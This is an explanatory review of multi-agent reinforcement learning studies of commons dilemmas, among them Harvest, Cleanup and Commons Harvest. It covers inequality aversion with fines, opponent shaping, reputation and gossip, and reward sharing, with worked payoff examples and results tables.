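With 10 tokens each, the agents earned about 43% of the maximum surplus, compared with 37% for the human groups. With 25 tokens each, the agents earned about −10%, compared with −3% for the human groups. The equilibrium is the same in both cases, so the incentive alone can't explain the much worse result with 25 tokens. The deepest drops in the agents' cycles came when agents followed rules that had them put in all their tokens at once. Agents used these rules less often over time.

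The agents did better when they could exchange their most successful investments. Every five rounds, each agent shared the investment that had earned it the most, and each adopted the suggestion that looked best for itself. All the agents eventually settled on investing the same number of tokens, although this often took more than 100 rounds. That number varied between runs from 4 per agent, which gave 98% of the maximum surplus, to 8, which gave the equilibrium's 39%.

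At 4 tokens each, an agent could still have gained by putting in more. Deadman and colleagues explain that the groups settled where no agent had a better-performing alternative, meaning one among its own few rules. So a group of learners can hold back because none has found a way to profit by putting in more. In another version, a central authority recommended whichever suggested investment would be best for the group, usually 4 or 5 tokens each. The agents adopted it immediately, but after a few rounds one or more switched to something that seemed to pay them better.

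Macy and Flache (2002) studied an even simpler learner, which makes no estimates of future reward. It has a probability of cooperating and an aspiration level. It becomes more likely to repeat a choice if the payoff is above that level, and less likely if the payoff is below it. *Reinforcement Learning Dynamics in Social Dilemmas* (Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Gotts, 2008) replicated the model and worked out its dynamics.

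In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators get 3 each and two defectors get 1 each. If only one player defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0. The aspiration level is 2, so players are satisfied with payoffs above 2 and dissatisfied with payoffs below it. Suppose both players start with a 50% chance of cooperating and have a learning rate of 0.5. If both cooperate, both are satisfied, and their chance of cooperating rises to 62.5%. It rises by the same amount if both defect, because both are dissatisfied with defecting. If only one defects, the chance falls to 25% for both, because the defector is satisfied with defecting and the cooperator is dissatisfied with cooperating.

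These forces balance when each player cooperates about 37% of the time. Macy and Flache called this a self-correcting equilibrium, because the players drift back to it after small departures. A lucky streak of joint cooperation can carry them to a self-reinforcing equilibrium, where both always cooperate and neither has a reason to change. In some of Macy and Flache's experiments, every run ended in lasting cooperation, even though defecting is the dominant choice in each round.

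This cooperation is fragile if players make mistakes. Under the model's updating rule, if one of two steady cooperators defects by accident and both learn from the result, each player's chance of cooperating falls from 100% to 50%. Izquierdo and colleagues found that even a little randomness can change the model's behaviour dramatically.

The same payoffs can thus lead to defection or cooperation, depending on whether a learner compares its actions with each other or with an aspiration level. This supports the view that the learning rule matters, but only in a two-player game with no resource to deplete.

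### Concern for the future when a resource can collapse

Restraint can also benefit users who neither remember one another's choices nor make agreements, if over-use risks a lasting collapse. Barfuss, Donges and colleagues (2020), in *Caring for the future can turn tragedy into comedy*, worked out when this happens. In their model, the environment is either prosperous or degraded, and each agent that defects makes a collapse more likely. After a collapse, agents can only wait for the environment to recover.

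In the university lecture *Dynamic Interactions*, Barfuss (2024) derives the conditions for two agents. In a prosperous year, each gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets −2. Each defector adds one percentage point to the yearly chance of collapse, and a degraded environment has a 1 in 10,000 chance of recovering each year.

Suppose each agent gets −5 in every degraded year. By the lecture's formulas, defecting is the best choice whatever the other agent does if the discount factor is below about 0.970. Between 0.970 and 0.995, an agent does best to match the other, so mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria. Above 0.995, cooperating is best whatever the other does, which Barfuss and colleagues call a comedy of the commons. If each agent instead gets more than about −4 in a degraded year, no discount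 factor below 1 makes cooperating the better response to a defector.

In that model, agents also affect each other's rewards directly. *Ecologically-mediated collective action in commons with tipping elements* (Barfuss, Donges and Bethge, 2024) studies a version closer to an orchard, where agents affect each other only through the environment. An exercise accompanying the lecture sets out this version for two agents that choose between conserving and intensive use. Suppose conserving brings a reward of 0.5 per step, intensive use brings 1 and a degraded environment brings nothing. At each step, each intensive user adds 10 percentage points to the chance of collapse, and a degraded environment has a 10% chance of recovering. The table gives one agent's total discounted reward at two discount factors.

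| Discount factor | This agent's choice | Other agent conserves | Other agent uses intensively |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | Conserve | 10.0 | 5.4 |
| 0.95 | Use intensively | 10.9 | 6.9 |
| 0.99 | Conserve | 50.0 | 23.6 |
| 0.99 | Use intensively | 47.2 | 28.4 |

With a discount factor of 0.95, intensive use is better for each agent whatever the other does. At 0.99, each agent does best by matching the other, as on the fragile lake, so two patient learners can still get stuck in over-use.

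These thresholds describe what benefits agents that know the consequences of their choices. Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Collaboration in uncertain times can turn tragedy into comedy* (2020) reports that the 2020 study also modelled reinforcement learners, which had to adjust their behaviour through experience. *Evolution of cooperation in the public goods game with Q-learning* (2024) finds that Q-learners with higher discount factors generally cooperate more, except in an intermediate range of returns on contributions.

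### Learners that take account of how others learn

An independent learner doesn't account for how its current behaviour changes what the others will learn. Opponent-shaping methods are designed to use this effect. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) divides them into methods that build the opponent's next update into an agent's learning rule and methods that learn from experience how an agent's actions influence the opponent's updates.

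Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, developed a simpler method that they could apply to Commons Harvest. It uses advantages, which measure how much better an action is for an agent than its average result in that situation. Ordinary policy-gradient learning makes an action more likely if its advantage is positive. With several agents, Advantage Alignment replaces agent $i$'s advantage at step $t$ with

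$$A^{*i}_t = A^i_t + \beta\gamma\left(\sum_{k<t}\gamma^{t-k}A^i_k\right)\sum_{j\neq i}A^j_t$$

The sum in brackets is large if the agent has recently done better than expected. The last sum is the benefit of the current step to everyone else, and $\beta$ sets how much the extra term counts.

For example, suppose $\beta$ is 1, there is no discounting, and sparing an apple has an advantage of −1 for the agent and a combined advantage of 0.8 for the others. If the agent's past advantages add up to 2, the modified advantage is −1 + 2 × 0.8, or 0.6, so the agent becomes more likely to spare apples. If they add up to −2, the modified advantage is −2.6, and the agent becomes less likely to do so. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, agents trained with this rule learned something close to tit-for-tat, where each player copies the other's previous move.

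In Commons Harvest, seven agents share six patches of apples and can zap one another. In each test, five copies of a trained agent played alongside two agents that harvest greedily. The score was the copies' average reward, scaled so that a random agent gets 0 and a reference agent trained to exploit others gets 1. The best Advantage Alignment agent averaged 1.63 over two such tests, while no other method averaged more than 0.94. Duque and colleagues selected the best of ten training runs, following the rules of an earlier competition, so 1.63 is a best-case result rather than a typical one.

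The agents' behaviour depended heavily on $\beta$. At 0.5, most runs produced agents that ate apples as fast as they could. At 1, the researchers found agents that each guarded a patch, zapped anyone who approached and harvested with moderate restraint. At 2, most runs produced agents that moved around the patches and ate only some of the apples on each. A group made up entirely of these roaming agents earned the most, but greedy agents could exploit them, and they did poorly in the evaluation. The score of 1.63 came from the agents that guarded patches.

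This is good evidence that the learning rule affects whether agents over-use a commons, because the orchard and its rewards stayed the same while $\beta$ changed. It doesn't show that the incentive had disappeared. The best-scoring agents reduced the externality by keeping others out, much like the agent with the only beam in 2017. The agents that shared the patches left an opportunity for greedy harvesters. Training also estimated their advantages using the other agents' rewards, which an independent learner doesn't have.

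Duque and colleagues also prove that the extra term is zero when the agents are already at a Nash equilibrium. If over-use by everyone is such an equilibrium, Advantage Alignment can encourage restraint only before the agents reach it exactly.

Other work has extended these methods. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (2024) reports cooperation between agents that take account of one another's learning, in another social dilemma adapted from the Melting Pot suite. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) applies Advantage Alignment to investment decisions.

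Bharadwaj and colleagues changed the learning rule more radically. A Kant-Q agent updates an estimate only when all agents have just chosen the same action, and a single yes-or-no signal indicates whether they have. It therefore compares what happens if everybody takes with what happens if everybody holds back, and never learns the value of taking while others hold back. In the apple example, if all $n$ users try to take the apple, each gets $1/n$ of an apple on average. If all leave it, each gets $\gamma^k v/n$. The number of users cancels out, so holding back is better whenever $\gamma^k v$ exceeds 1, which is the same condition as for a sole owner.

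This also removes the problem of partners changing their behaviour, because the other agents' behaviour affects when an agent updates its estimates but not what it learns on average. Bharadwaj and colleagues prove that the agents' estimates converge. In a simulated fishery with up to 200 agents, Kant-Q sustained the stock with equal catches. Groups that large need to coordinate their random exploration, since hundreds of agents exploring separately would rarely all choose the same action.

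Kant-Q agents have no defence against an ordinary learner that joins them. When the newcomer takes and they hold back, the actions don't match, so the Kant-Q agents learn nothing from its behaviour and keep holding back. The original inequality still applies to the newcomer, which gains by taking when there are three or more users in the apple example.

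## Harvest with fines: agents that dislike unequal rewards

Kant-Q and Advantage Alignment change how agents learn from their rewards. In 2018, Hughes and colleagues kept an ordinary learning algorithm and changed the rewards. In laboratory games, some people give up money to make outcomes more equal, and economists had used this to explain why groups cooperate more than purely selfish players would. Hughes and colleagues gave learning agents a similar motive and tested whether it would stop them from stripping a shared orchard. An agent "dislikes" inequality only in the sense that the reward it learns from drops when it collects more or fewer apples than the others.

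### An orchard with fines

Harvest is a five-agent version of the 2017 orchard. Each agent gets a reward of 1 for each apple it collects and sees a window of 15 by 15 squares. An episode lasts 1,000 steps. As in the 2017 version, apples regrow faster where more apples remain within two squares.

| Apples nearby | Chance of regrowth per step | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Never regrows |
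| 1 | 0.005 | 200 steps |
| 2 | 0.02 | 50 steps |
| 3 or more | 0.05 | 20 steps |

On the plus-shaped patch of five squares from the earlier example, agents that always leave three apples can still pick about 100 per episode. If they leave only one, they get about 20, half as many as under the 2017 rules.

The beam now fines its target instead of removing it. When a shot hits, the agent that fired loses 1 reward and the target loses 50, while a miss has no penalty. Every agent stays in the orchard, so fines can protect the trees only by changing how agents pick.

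An apple is worth 1 and a fine is 50, so a 2% chance of being fined is enough to cancel the reward from taking an apple. But as in the token game, a purely selfish agent has little reason to give up reward to fine another agent.

### Comparing restraint with taking

To draw a Schelling diagram, Hughes and colleagues needed some agents that limited their harvest and others that didn't. Writing such policies by hand isn't practical in a game like this, so they used reinforcement learning to train them, changing the orchard so that certain agents could not pick apples where few were left. They then measured the average return to each kind of agent in groups with different mixes of the two.

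Let $C(\ell)$ be the return to an agent that holds back when $\ell$ of the other four do, and $D(\ell)$ the return to an agent that takes freely. By the definition given earlier, Harvest is a social dilemma if

$$C(4) > D(0) \qquad \text{and} \qquad C(4) > C(0)$$

and $D(\ell) > C(\ell)$ when $\ell$ is small (fear), when it is large (greed), or both. Hughes and colleagues call the dilemma intertemporal if, in addition, over-use always brings the most reward over a short enough period.

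Harvest met the definition. This result is more relevant to the 2017 claim about restraint than the 2017 diagrams of beam use were, but it does not show that taking is dominant, because a game can meet the definition through fear alone, as the fragile lake does.

### Having less and having more

The economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed a formula in 1999 for how much a person values an outcome when others' outcomes matter too. If player $i$ gets $r_i$ in a game with $N$ players, its utility is

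$$U_i = r_i - \frac{\alpha}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\max(r_j - r_i,\,0) - \frac{\beta}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\max(r_i - r_j,\,0)$$

The first sum represents the dislike of having less than others, which Hughes and colleagues compare to envy, and the second represents the dislike of having more, which they compare to guilt. Their best results came from $\alpha = 5$ and $\beta = 0.05$. At those values, an agent with 10 apples has a utility of 10 − 20, or −10, when the other four agents have 14 each. An agent with 14 apples has a utility of 13.8 when the other four have 10 each, so being ahead lowers its utility by only 0.2.

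The formula covers games in which everybody gets one payoff at the end. In Harvest, agents pick apples at different moments, and comparing rewards step by step would make whoever had just picked an apple look rich. Hughes and colleagues therefore gave each agent a running total that fades with time,

$$e_j^t = \gamma\lambda\, e_j^{t-1} + r_j^t$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $\lambda$ is another number that controls the fading. An agent's reward at each step is its own apple or fine, minus the two penalties calculated from these totals instead of from $r$. Every agent can see everybody's running total.

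They checked that the motive produced recognisable behaviour in very simple two-player games. Ordinary agents had no reason to press a button that gave apples away, and didn't learn to. Agents that disliked having more than the other player did press it, even when this could only reduce their own harvest. Agents that disliked having less than the other player pressed a different button that destroyed the richer player's apples, though they gained nothing by it. People make similar choices in the dictator game, where one person decides how much of a sum to give an anonymous stranger. A purely selfish player would give nothing, but most people offer between 10% and 50%.

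### One agent polices four others

Five ordinary agents failed to sustain the orchard in Harvest even though all of them could issue fines. When all five disliked having more than others, the group ate slightly more apples and sustained the orchard slightly better. Disliking having less than others worked much better, even when only one agent had this motive and the other four were ordinary learners.

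The formula shows why such an agent starts issuing fines. Suppose its running total is 2, one fast-picking rival has 8, and the other three agents have 2 each. With $\alpha$ at 5, the gap of 6 reduces the agent's reward by 7.5 at every step until the totals change. If it fines the rival, its own total falls to 1 and the rival's falls to −42. The agent is now slightly behind the other three, which reduces its reward by 3.75, and issuing the fine takes away another 1. The combined loss of 4.75 is smaller than 7.5, so fining the rival leaves the agent better off immediately.

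The four ordinary agents still learn only from their own apples and fines. They hold back because the policing agent has made over-harvesting expensive.

However, the policing agent reacts to who has more, not to damage, so it does not distinguish a rival that picks quickly from a full patch from one that takes the last apple. Hughes and colleagues suggest that policing works in Harvest partly because the other agents' efforts to avoid the policing agent may themselves be restraint.

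Each hit also takes 51 points from the group, the reward for eating 51 apples. The group ate many more apples than ordinary agents did, but lost so much of the gain to fines that Hughes and colleagues call the resulting cooperation "grossly inefficient". People in the token game had the same problem when they could fine one another but couldn't talk.

### When the signal arrives late

Hughes and colleagues argue that inequality is useful as an early warning. An agent that strips a patch causes harm that may not show up for hundreds of steps, but it immediately earns more than the others. A penalty based on the gap in rewards therefore comes soon after the behaviour that caused the gap.

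They tested this by delivering the penalty late. In Harvest, the policing agent no longer learned to police effectively, and the improvement in apple consumption disappeared. The same thing happened in Cleanup, the other game in the study, to agents that disliked having more than others.

This is good evidence that timing matters for learning to enforce restraint, but weaker evidence about why ordinary agents over-harvest. In Harvest, the agent that issued the fines received the penalty, and a fine reaches its target immediately, no matter how late the penalty that prompted it came. The experiment also compared two versions of an added reward and didn't test whether ordinary agents would harvest less if their own later apples counted sooner.

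### Why disliking having more does little in Harvest

In Cleanup, apples grow in an orchard only if somebody cleans a separate river. Cleaning brings no reward, so each agent does better by staying among the apples while others clean. Groups of agents that disliked having more than others did well, with two of the five agents doing most of the cleaning. An agent that has eaten more than the rest can shrink its lead by cleaning, because the others then have more to eat.

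In Harvest the same agent has to hold back from picking apples, and it gets a much less clear signal about when to do so. Hughes and colleagues attribute this to the changing layout of the apples, which makes the link between restraint and equality noisy. There also seems to be a simpler problem, since a group can use up the apples without any agent collecting much more than the others. In the two-agent version of Harvest in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, ordinary agents used up nearly all the apples and still scored 0.99 out of 1 for equality.

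The penalty also doesn't depend on which patch an apple comes from. Suppose $\gamma\lambda$ is 0.95. One apple then adds 1 to the running total now, 0.95 at the next step and so on, or 20 in all. If the apple puts an agent ahead of all the others and the weight on its dislike of being ahead is 0.05, the penalties eventually add up to 0.05 × 20 = 1, which equals the reward for the apple. With a lower weight, every apple is still worth taking, and with a higher one, none is. Neither gives the agent a reason to take an apple from a full patch but leave the last one on a sparse patch.

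Hughes and colleagues give another reason, based on how agents start out. If taking brings $d$ in the short run, holding back brings $c$, and $x$ agents out of $N$ hold back, then an agent that takes is ahead of the average by

$$(d-c)\,\frac{x}{N}$$

The lead, and therefore the penalty, is largest when nearly everyone holds back and zero when nobody does. This kind of dislike can help preserve restraint but can't do much to start it. The paper argues that Cleanup agents learn some cooperation early on, whereas Harvest agents first learn to take.

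### Later tests of inequality aversion

Later studies of Harvest had much less success with this motive. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference* used the same fines with two agents. The pair earned 0.43 per step when both disliked inequality, compared with 0.49 for ordinary agents. Agents that valued their partner's future rewards as well as fairness earned 0.72. These figures come from a single random seed, so the small difference between 0.43 and 0.49 means little. But the penalty for unequal rewards didn't prevent over-harvesting, because the agents still picked nearly everything. With five agents, a stronger concern for fairness made no significant difference until it was extreme, and even then the harvest fell from its peak.

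Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, ran a larger test in Commons Harvest with seven agents and the same fine of 1 and 50. They also objected that the 2018 design is hard to use outside a simulation, where agents can't usually see how rewarding something is for somebody else. In their alternative, each agent learns to predict its own reward from what it sees and does. It then applies the same predictor to what another agent sees and does, to estimate what it would have earned in the other's place.

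The table shows their results, averaged over eight training runs. The control condition rescales an agent's own reward and ignores the others completely.

| What agents learn from | Group's return per episode | Return of the poorest agent | Average step at which agents eat apples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own reward | 211 | 28 | 46 |
| Own reward, rescaled (control) | 302 | 31 | 108 |
| Dislike of inequality, others' true rewards | −1,935 | −771 | 88 |
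| Dislike of inequality, estimated rewards | 271 | 0.3 | 77 |
| Others' gains, estimated rewards | 416 | 8.5 | 195 |
| Others' gains, true rewards | 657 | 0.6 | 195 |

Ordinary agents stripped the orchard almost at once, but they ended with similar scores. The poorest of the seven had 28 points, compared with an average of 30, so there was again hardly any inequality for agents to dislike.

Agents using the version based on the 2018 formula did far worse than agents with no social motive. Their mean group return was −1,935. Only fines can make a group's return negative, and a mean that low requires an average of at least 38 hits per episode. The 95% interval extends 4,576 points on either side of the mean, so some runs must have been catastrophic and others not.

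The formula helps explain how this can happen when every agent dislikes having less. In the example above, the fined rival ends up with a running total of −42, about 44 behind each of the others. If it has the same dislike, with $\alpha$ at 5, this gap lowers its reward by about 219 per step, and the quickest way to narrow the gap is to fine everybody else. Hughes and colleagues expected the threat of retaliation to deter policing agents from fining one another. It may have done so in their groups of five, but it evidently isn't a reliable deterrent.

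These studies don't refute the 2018 result, because neither put a single policing agent among ordinary ones. Mohamed and colleagues also used a different learning algorithm. But they reproduced the 2018 success in Cleanup, where groups that disliked inequality collected 964 apples, compared with 248 for ordinary agents. They had to keep the agents' dislike of being ahead weak, because agents with a strong dislike stopped eating.

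The best method without access to others' rewards doesn't involve fairness, and it reached a group return of 416. An agent becomes more likely to repeat an action if the others then do better than expected. When it strips a patch, its estimate of the others' prospects falls, so the action gets less credit. The group's return was roughly double that of ordinary agents, though the interval overlaps slightly with that of the control. The gap widened to 646 against 187 with a smaller field of view and longer training. Giving agents the true rewards raised the group's return to 657, but a single agent collected about 560 of that.

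Another difficulty arises when some agents get more reward per apple than others. Under the original formula, an agent whose apples are worth twice as much looks greedy even if it picks no more than anybody else. *Fairness over Equality* (2026) tests inequality aversion in a version of Harvest with this difference and proposes changes to the formula to account for it.

### Gossip about who takes the last apple

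Reputation can direct punishment at the behaviour that harms the orchard, which a comparison of rewards can't do. In Wu and Silva's version of Harvest, where the beam removes its target as in 2017, agents rate the others they can see from −1 to 1. These ratings depend partly on whether an agent takes or spares the last apples in view. Firing the beam at an agent with a good reputation also counts against the one that fires, but firing at an agent with a bad reputation doesn't.

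Agents then average their opinions with those of others within a certain distance. Wu and Silva compared no gossip, gossip within five squares, and gossip that reached everyone. In all three cases, agents harvested more than twice as much as ordinary learners. With wider gossip, agents harvested more sustainably and results varied less between runs. When gossip reached everyone, agents also aimed the beam more accurately at those with bad reputations, but rewards were less equal, perhaps because an agent with a bad reputation became a target wherever it went. Gossip within five squares kept most of the gain in sustainability without making rewards less equal.

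The improvement is large, but so is the reward for a good reputation. At every step, an agent receives its current reputation as a reward on top of any apple. An average reputation of 0.5 therefore brings 50 points every 100 steps, while a whole episode brings only about 110 apples. The researchers also wrote the rule that sparing the last apples is good, so the agents learned to follow a well-rewarded conservation norm, which is easier than inventing one. All the agents gossiped honestly, whereas a real fishing village would also have to cope with people who lie about their competitors.

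### People and agents in Cleanup

The studies so far compare agents with other agents. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of reputation and cooperation in human groups* (McKee, Hughes and colleagues, 2021) compares agents with people in Cleanup, a public-goods game where players have to give up some of their own reward to do something useful. Its results are therefore only indirect evidence about Harvest, where players have to leave apples unpicked.

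The researchers recruited 120 people, who played in groups of five for 14 rounds of about two minutes. In half the rounds, each player had a different colour and everyone could see how much each had cleaned. In the other half, the other players all looked alike and their contributions were hidden. The researchers also trained 120 agents under each condition. These agents lost reward if they had cleaned less than the group average, and lost a little if they had cleaned more.

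Both people and agents cleaned more and earned more when they could identify one another. Both also took turns at the river instead of dividing it into territories, and groups that took turns more did better. In a later account of the same experiment, *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game*, Hughes, Zhu and colleagues (2025) suggest that turn-taking is easier to learn than dividing the river. A player in the orchard can see somebody leave the river and soon notices fewer apples, whereas players wandering at random would rarely stay in separate territories long enough to discover that the arrangement works.

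They also argue that models based on unequal rewards would not predict the effect of anonymity, because such models depend on how much everybody has, which is the same whether or not players can tell who is who. They didn't test this by training those agents with and without anonymity, but the argument suggests that disliking inequality isn't the whole explanation for human cooperation.

McKee and colleagues drew a Schelling diagram from the human data by dividing players into those who cleaned a lot and those who cleaned little.

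| What the other four did | Apples for a player who cleaned a lot | Apples for a player who cleaned little |
|---|---|---|
| All cleaned little | 150 | 110 |
| All cleaned a lot | 372 | 466 |

On these numbers, a player does better by free-riding when everyone else cleans (greed), but does better by cleaning when nobody else does, so there is no fear. Free-riding is therefore not dominant, and a group in which everyone free-rides is not in equilibrium. These numbers call for some caution because players chose how much to clean, and people who were good at the game may have both cleaned more and collected more.

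### Are these agents still self-interested?

These results arguably don't contradict the economists' prediction, which concerns agents that care only about their own harvest. The agents here were also made to dislike unequal rewards, and ordinary agents still depleted Harvest. *Cooperation and Reputation Dynamics with Reinforcement Learning* (2021) likewise finds that a reputation system alone doesn't lead learning agents to cooperate, though it can when combined with added rewards.

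Hughes, Zhu and colleagues partly disagree with this reading. By the end of training, the reputation penalty was tiny compared with the reward from apples, so they regard it as a nudge that helped agents discover cleaning. But a penalty can be tiny because every agent avoids it, and such a penalty still changes incentives. In the paper's model, each agent has a fading count of its recent cleaning. If four agents clean on one step in ten and the fifth never does, the fifth loses about 7 points per step, far more than it could gain by picking apples.

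The better reply is that people aren't purely self-interested either. In laboratory dictator games, people give money to strangers, and 30% of the people in the on-screen foraging experiment never stole a token, even though they could have gained by stealing. If the prediction applies only to agents with no such motives, it may be correct but hardly apply to a fishing village. But this doesn't make the 2018 formula a good model of people. Human groups with fines sometimes wasted their gains, but none of those described earlier did nearly as much damage as the seven agents whose fines on one another reduced their return to −1,935.

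The four ordinary agents in the policed orchard fit neither side's argument as neatly. Their motives were unchanged, and they held back for selfish reasons, in an orchard where one unusual agent was willing to give up some of its own reward to punish over-harvesting. A community may therefore need only a few such agents, but they have to come from somewhere. Hughes, Zhu and colleagues describe a 2019 study by Wang and colleagues in which agents' social motives could evolve over generations. Altruistic motives did not evolve when each agent's reproductive success depended only on its own rewards, but they could when the success of a group's members was linked.

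## How the number of agents and the sharing of reward change the outcome

Agents can also link their success directly by each passing part of its reward to the others. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* measures the incentive to over-use an orchard by finding how much reward agents have to share before they stop over-using it. To get agents that over-used the orchard in the first place, the researchers started training with one agent and added more, which also showed how the outcome changes with group size.

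### From one agent to seven

The orchard was Commons Harvest, with four large patches of apples and two small ones. Apples regrow slowly in this game. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) gives the chance of regrowth per step as 0.025 with at least three apples nearby, 0.005 with two and 0.001 with one, so the average waits are 40, 200 and 1,000 steps. An episode lasted 2,000 steps.

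The agents learned independently with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm that changes a policy in small steps towards actions that turned out better than expected. Each agent had its own neural network, so different agents could learn different policies. The researchers trained a single agent for 9,000 episodes, added a second, trained both for another 9,000, and continued this way until there were seven. They ran the whole procedure five times with different random seeds.

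The lone agent produced the largest harvest. Groups of two to four harvested less but kept the orchard in good condition in all five runs. With five to seven agents, the harvest collapsed because the agents quickly ate all the apples and nothing grew back. Over-harvesting raised an agent's own reward at first, but once all of them did it, they were all worse off.

The researchers attribute this to the externality described earlier. With two agents, each bears half of the loss from slower regrowth, but with five, each bears only a fifth. If the externality were the whole explanation, the earlier condition for sparing an apple would imply that a spared apple is worth between four and five apples to the group, since an agent gains from restraint when it receives a quarter of that value but not when it receives a fifth. The number of users also matters in the fish war, but the stock there declines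 gradually as users are added, whereas the orchard can collapse suddenly because an emptied patch never recovers.

### Other possible causes of the collapse

More agents also put more pressure on the same trees. In Cleanup, the researchers scaled apple growth to the number of agents, but they describe no such adjustment for Commons Harvest. Seven agents could therefore strip a patch faster than two, even if each agent picked just as cautiously.

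The layout may matter too. With four large patches, up to four agents can have one each, but a fifth has to share or use a small one. If the smaller groups spread out this way, each agent had a nearly private plot, and the group avoided the dilemma without solving it. The researchers don't report whether the agents kept to separate patches.

The larger groups also came later in training. In the 2017 orchard, twelve agents went from plenty to depletion just by training longer, so four agents might also have collapsed with more training. But in a separate test, the researchers put seven agents together straight after training each one alone, and they didn't learn to sustain the orchard either, so the stages in between weren't necessary for seven agents to fail.

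Group size can also affect what agents discover. The same study included a game in which five agents eat mushrooms. A red mushroom gives 1 to the agent that eats it, while a green one gives 2, split among everybody. Eating either kind makes more of that kind grow. Green mushrooms are the better choice in the long run even for a selfish agent, because the others then eat more of them too. Agents that trained as a group of five from the start didn't learn this and ate almost only red ones. Agents that began alone and gradually gained partners did learn it, probably because a green mushroom gives 2 to a lone agent but only 0.4 to each of five. Failure to discover the better choice seems a less likely explanation for the orchard, where the agents had already learned to harvest well alone.

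### Sharing rewards by agreement

Willis, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer*, proposed that agents commit to an exchange before the game starts. Each keeps a share $s$ of its reward and divides the rest equally among the others. If $R_i$ is what agent $i$ collects and there are $n$ agents, it ends up with

$$R'_i = s R_i + \frac{1-s}{n-1}\sum_{j\neq i} R_j$$

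Agents keep all of their own reward when $s$, the share each one keeps, is 1. When $s$ is $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of agents, they all receive the group's average, which researchers call a common reward. The self-interest level is the largest $s$ at which cooperation is still each agent's best choice, whatever the others do. The lower this level, the stronger the selfish incentive and the more reward agents must share to overcome it.

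In one of their examples, a player gains 1 by defecting and gives the other player 3 by cooperating. After the exchange, the player gets $s$ from defecting and $3(1-s)$ from cooperating. These are equal when $s = 3/4$, so the level is 3/4. If cooperating instead gives a total of 3, split equally among $n-1$ other players, the level is $3/(n+2)$, which is 3/5 for three players and 1/3 for seven. The benefit to the group is the same, but each recipient passes a smaller part of its gain back to the player that cooperated.

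In the earlier orchard example, sparing an apple was worth 2.45 apples now. Suppose seven agents share the tree equally. If they all wait, each collects the equivalent of 0.35 apples, and exchanging rewards doesn't change this because they all have the same amount. An agent that takes the apple now gets 1 and keeps $s$ of it. Taking the apple is better with no sharing, and it is still better when $s$ is 0.5, because the agent keeps 0.5 apples instead of getting 0.35 by waiting. The agent does better to wait only if it keeps less than 35% of the apple.

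Unlike fines, this arrangement doesn't require anyone to decide who has taken too much. But the commitment has to be binding, because an agent that has just picked a lot of apples would gain by backing out.

Agents may also be able to share less if they choose carefully whom to share with. Willis and colleagues describe three players in a circle, where each one's cooperation gives 3 to the next player only. By the same arithmetic, each player can keep 3/5 of its reward if it shares with both of the others, but 3/4 if it shares only with the player whose cooperation benefits it. In an orchard, this might mean sharing only with agents that use the same patch.

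### How much sharing Commons Harvest needs

The researchers estimated the level in Commons Harvest by taking the seven agents that had learned to strip the orchard and increasing how much reward they shared in steps. They trained the agents for 9,000 episodes at each step. The table gives the results near the turning point.

| Share each agent keeps | Value of its own apple relative to another agent's | Mean group harvest | Standard deviation over five runs |
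|---|---|---|---|
| 0.46 | 5 times | 208 | 231 |
| 0.33 | 3 times | 295 | 171 |
| 0.29 | 2.5 times | 540 | 45 |
| 0.25 | 2 times | 510 | 48 |
| 0.22 | 1.7 times | 524 | 30 |

All five runs had recovered once agents kept only 29% of their own reward, and sharing more brought no further improvement. The researchers therefore put the self-interest level between 0.29 and 0.33. For Cleanup, they put it between 0.25 and 0.29.

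When each agent keeps 0.29 of its own reward, an agent that picks 100 apples keeps 29 and gives about 12 to each of the other six. If all seven pick the same number, each gets back as much as it gives away, so no agent's total changes. But an agent that picks one extra apple keeps only 0.29 of it. The incentive to over-use the orchard is strong by this measure, since agents had to give away roughly 70% of their rewards to overcome it. They did not have to share all rewards equally, which would have left each agent with only 14% of its own.

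This result doesn't fit well with the simple explanation of the group-size effect. By the apple calculation, a level between 0.29 and 0.33 implies that a spared apple is worth only 2.1 to 2.3 apples to the group, about half the value implied by the collapse between four and five agents. One likely reason is that a spared apple has less chance of surviving among seven agents, especially when they already strip every patch. If so, the level partly reflects how hard it is to escape a bad equilibrium.

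In a further test that supports this, the seven agents started from what they had learned alone. They came to sustain the orchard, though more slowly, even when they kept a slightly larger share of their reward than the estimated level. Agents may therefore need to share more to recover from over-use than to avoid it.

The estimate is also less precise than its narrow range suggests. The standard deviation, 0.46, is larger than the mean, so some runs must have done much better than others. Some of the improvement could also have come from additional training, since the agents shared more as training went on. The researchers acknowledge that longer training or more runs might give a somewhat different figure.

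Even the recovered groups harvested less than one agent had on its own. The researchers point out that under a common reward, all seven agents would gain if one harvested as the lone agent had and the other six stood in an empty corner. They attribute the shortfall to the difficulty of coordinating independent learners. The self-interest level therefore measures how much reward sharing is needed to match a team whose harvest is far from the best possible.

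They suggest that fishing nations could exchange part of their profits in the same way, because quotas leave each nation with a reason to overfish. But governments would have to trust one another's accounts, and a nation that expected to keep 29% of its profits would have a strong reason to understate them.

### Two agents that can stun each other

Two agents sustained the trees in Commons Harvest, but in Harvest, another version of the orchard, two agents face a prisoner's dilemma. Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026) measured the average reward per step for cooperation and defection in Harvest in *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*. A cooperating agent never stuns the other and sometimes waits for apples to regrow, while a defecting agent stuns the other and harvests without restraint.

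| This agent | Other agent cooperates | Other agent defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | 0.3 | −0.01 |
| Defects | 0.9 | 0.06 |

An agent that cooperates while the other defects gets a negative reward, because each step subtracts 0.01 from its reward and it spends most of its time stunned. An agent gets more reward by defecting whatever the other does, but two defectors get only a fifth as much as two cooperators.

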